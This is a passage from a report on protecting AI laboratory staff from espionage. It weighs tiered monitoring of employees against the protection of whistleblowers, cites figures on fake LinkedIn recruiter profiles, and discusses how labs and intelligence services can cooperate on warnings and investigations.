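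Monitoring raises similar problems. At level 4 for training methods, the laboratory tracks building entries, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff with access to the most sensitive methods must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the laboratory reviews what they publish. Level 5 may require people to live on site. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worth it, although the sceptics mostly accepted the need for security and the supporters acknowledged the drawbacks.

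A system that can detect an employee writing to a cover company can also detect one writing to a regulator or a journalist. People who want to report wrongdoing will realize this and may be deterred, which can help a recruiter who poses as an ally of their cause. An employee with a trusted way to object inside the company has less reason to give documents to such a recruiter.

Whistleblower protection therefore belongs among the security measures, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place it at level 2, well before any surveillance of messages. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its own safety policy and added a way for employees to ask informal questions. The security team should not be able to read reports or questions sent through such channels. If fewer people use these channels after a new monitoring tool is introduced, or people with access start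 to resign or move their work conversations to private phones, the monitoring is probably doing harm. The staff who run the monitoring should be monitored too, since Laatsch worked on a programme for detecting insider threats.

### Help from platforms and security services

According to OODA Loop's *Spying on Professional Networking Platforms Continue to Proliferate Despite Warnings*, LinkedIn removed about 58 million fake profiles in the second half of 2022, blocking 84 per cent of them at registration. The other nine million or more existed for a while before they were removed. These figures are old and mostly describe crude accounts. Nearly all the careful profiles in the *LinkedOut?* experiment survived its first stage, and a spy service with a few good personas should expect similar results.

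Platforms could help more by warning the people a fake profile has already contacted, since employers don't know who those people are. A report from one engineer would then help protect the others, including those at other companies.

Security services have considered laboratory staff potential targets for some time. Dutch intelligence said in 2022 that Chinese and Russian operatives posing as fellow engineers or recruiters had contacted thousands of employees of high-tech companies. In October 2023, OODA Loop reports, the head of MI5 named artificial intelligence among the fields most at risk from approaches on LinkedIn. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) refers job seekers to *Applicant Beware*, guidance from the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of MI5. The Record quotes the authority's warning that the information recruiters want may not be classified or look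 like an obvious target. Laboratory staff need to hear this warning most, because an engineer can easily ignore a bulletin about soldiers and officials.

The services can also do things a company cannot, such as tracing payments or seizing a cover company's website. But their interests sometimes differ from the laboratory's. Investigators may want to let a fake recruiter keep writing so they can find out who is behind it, while the laboratory wants to warn its staff right away. Before the first report arrives, the two sides should agree on who decides in such cases.
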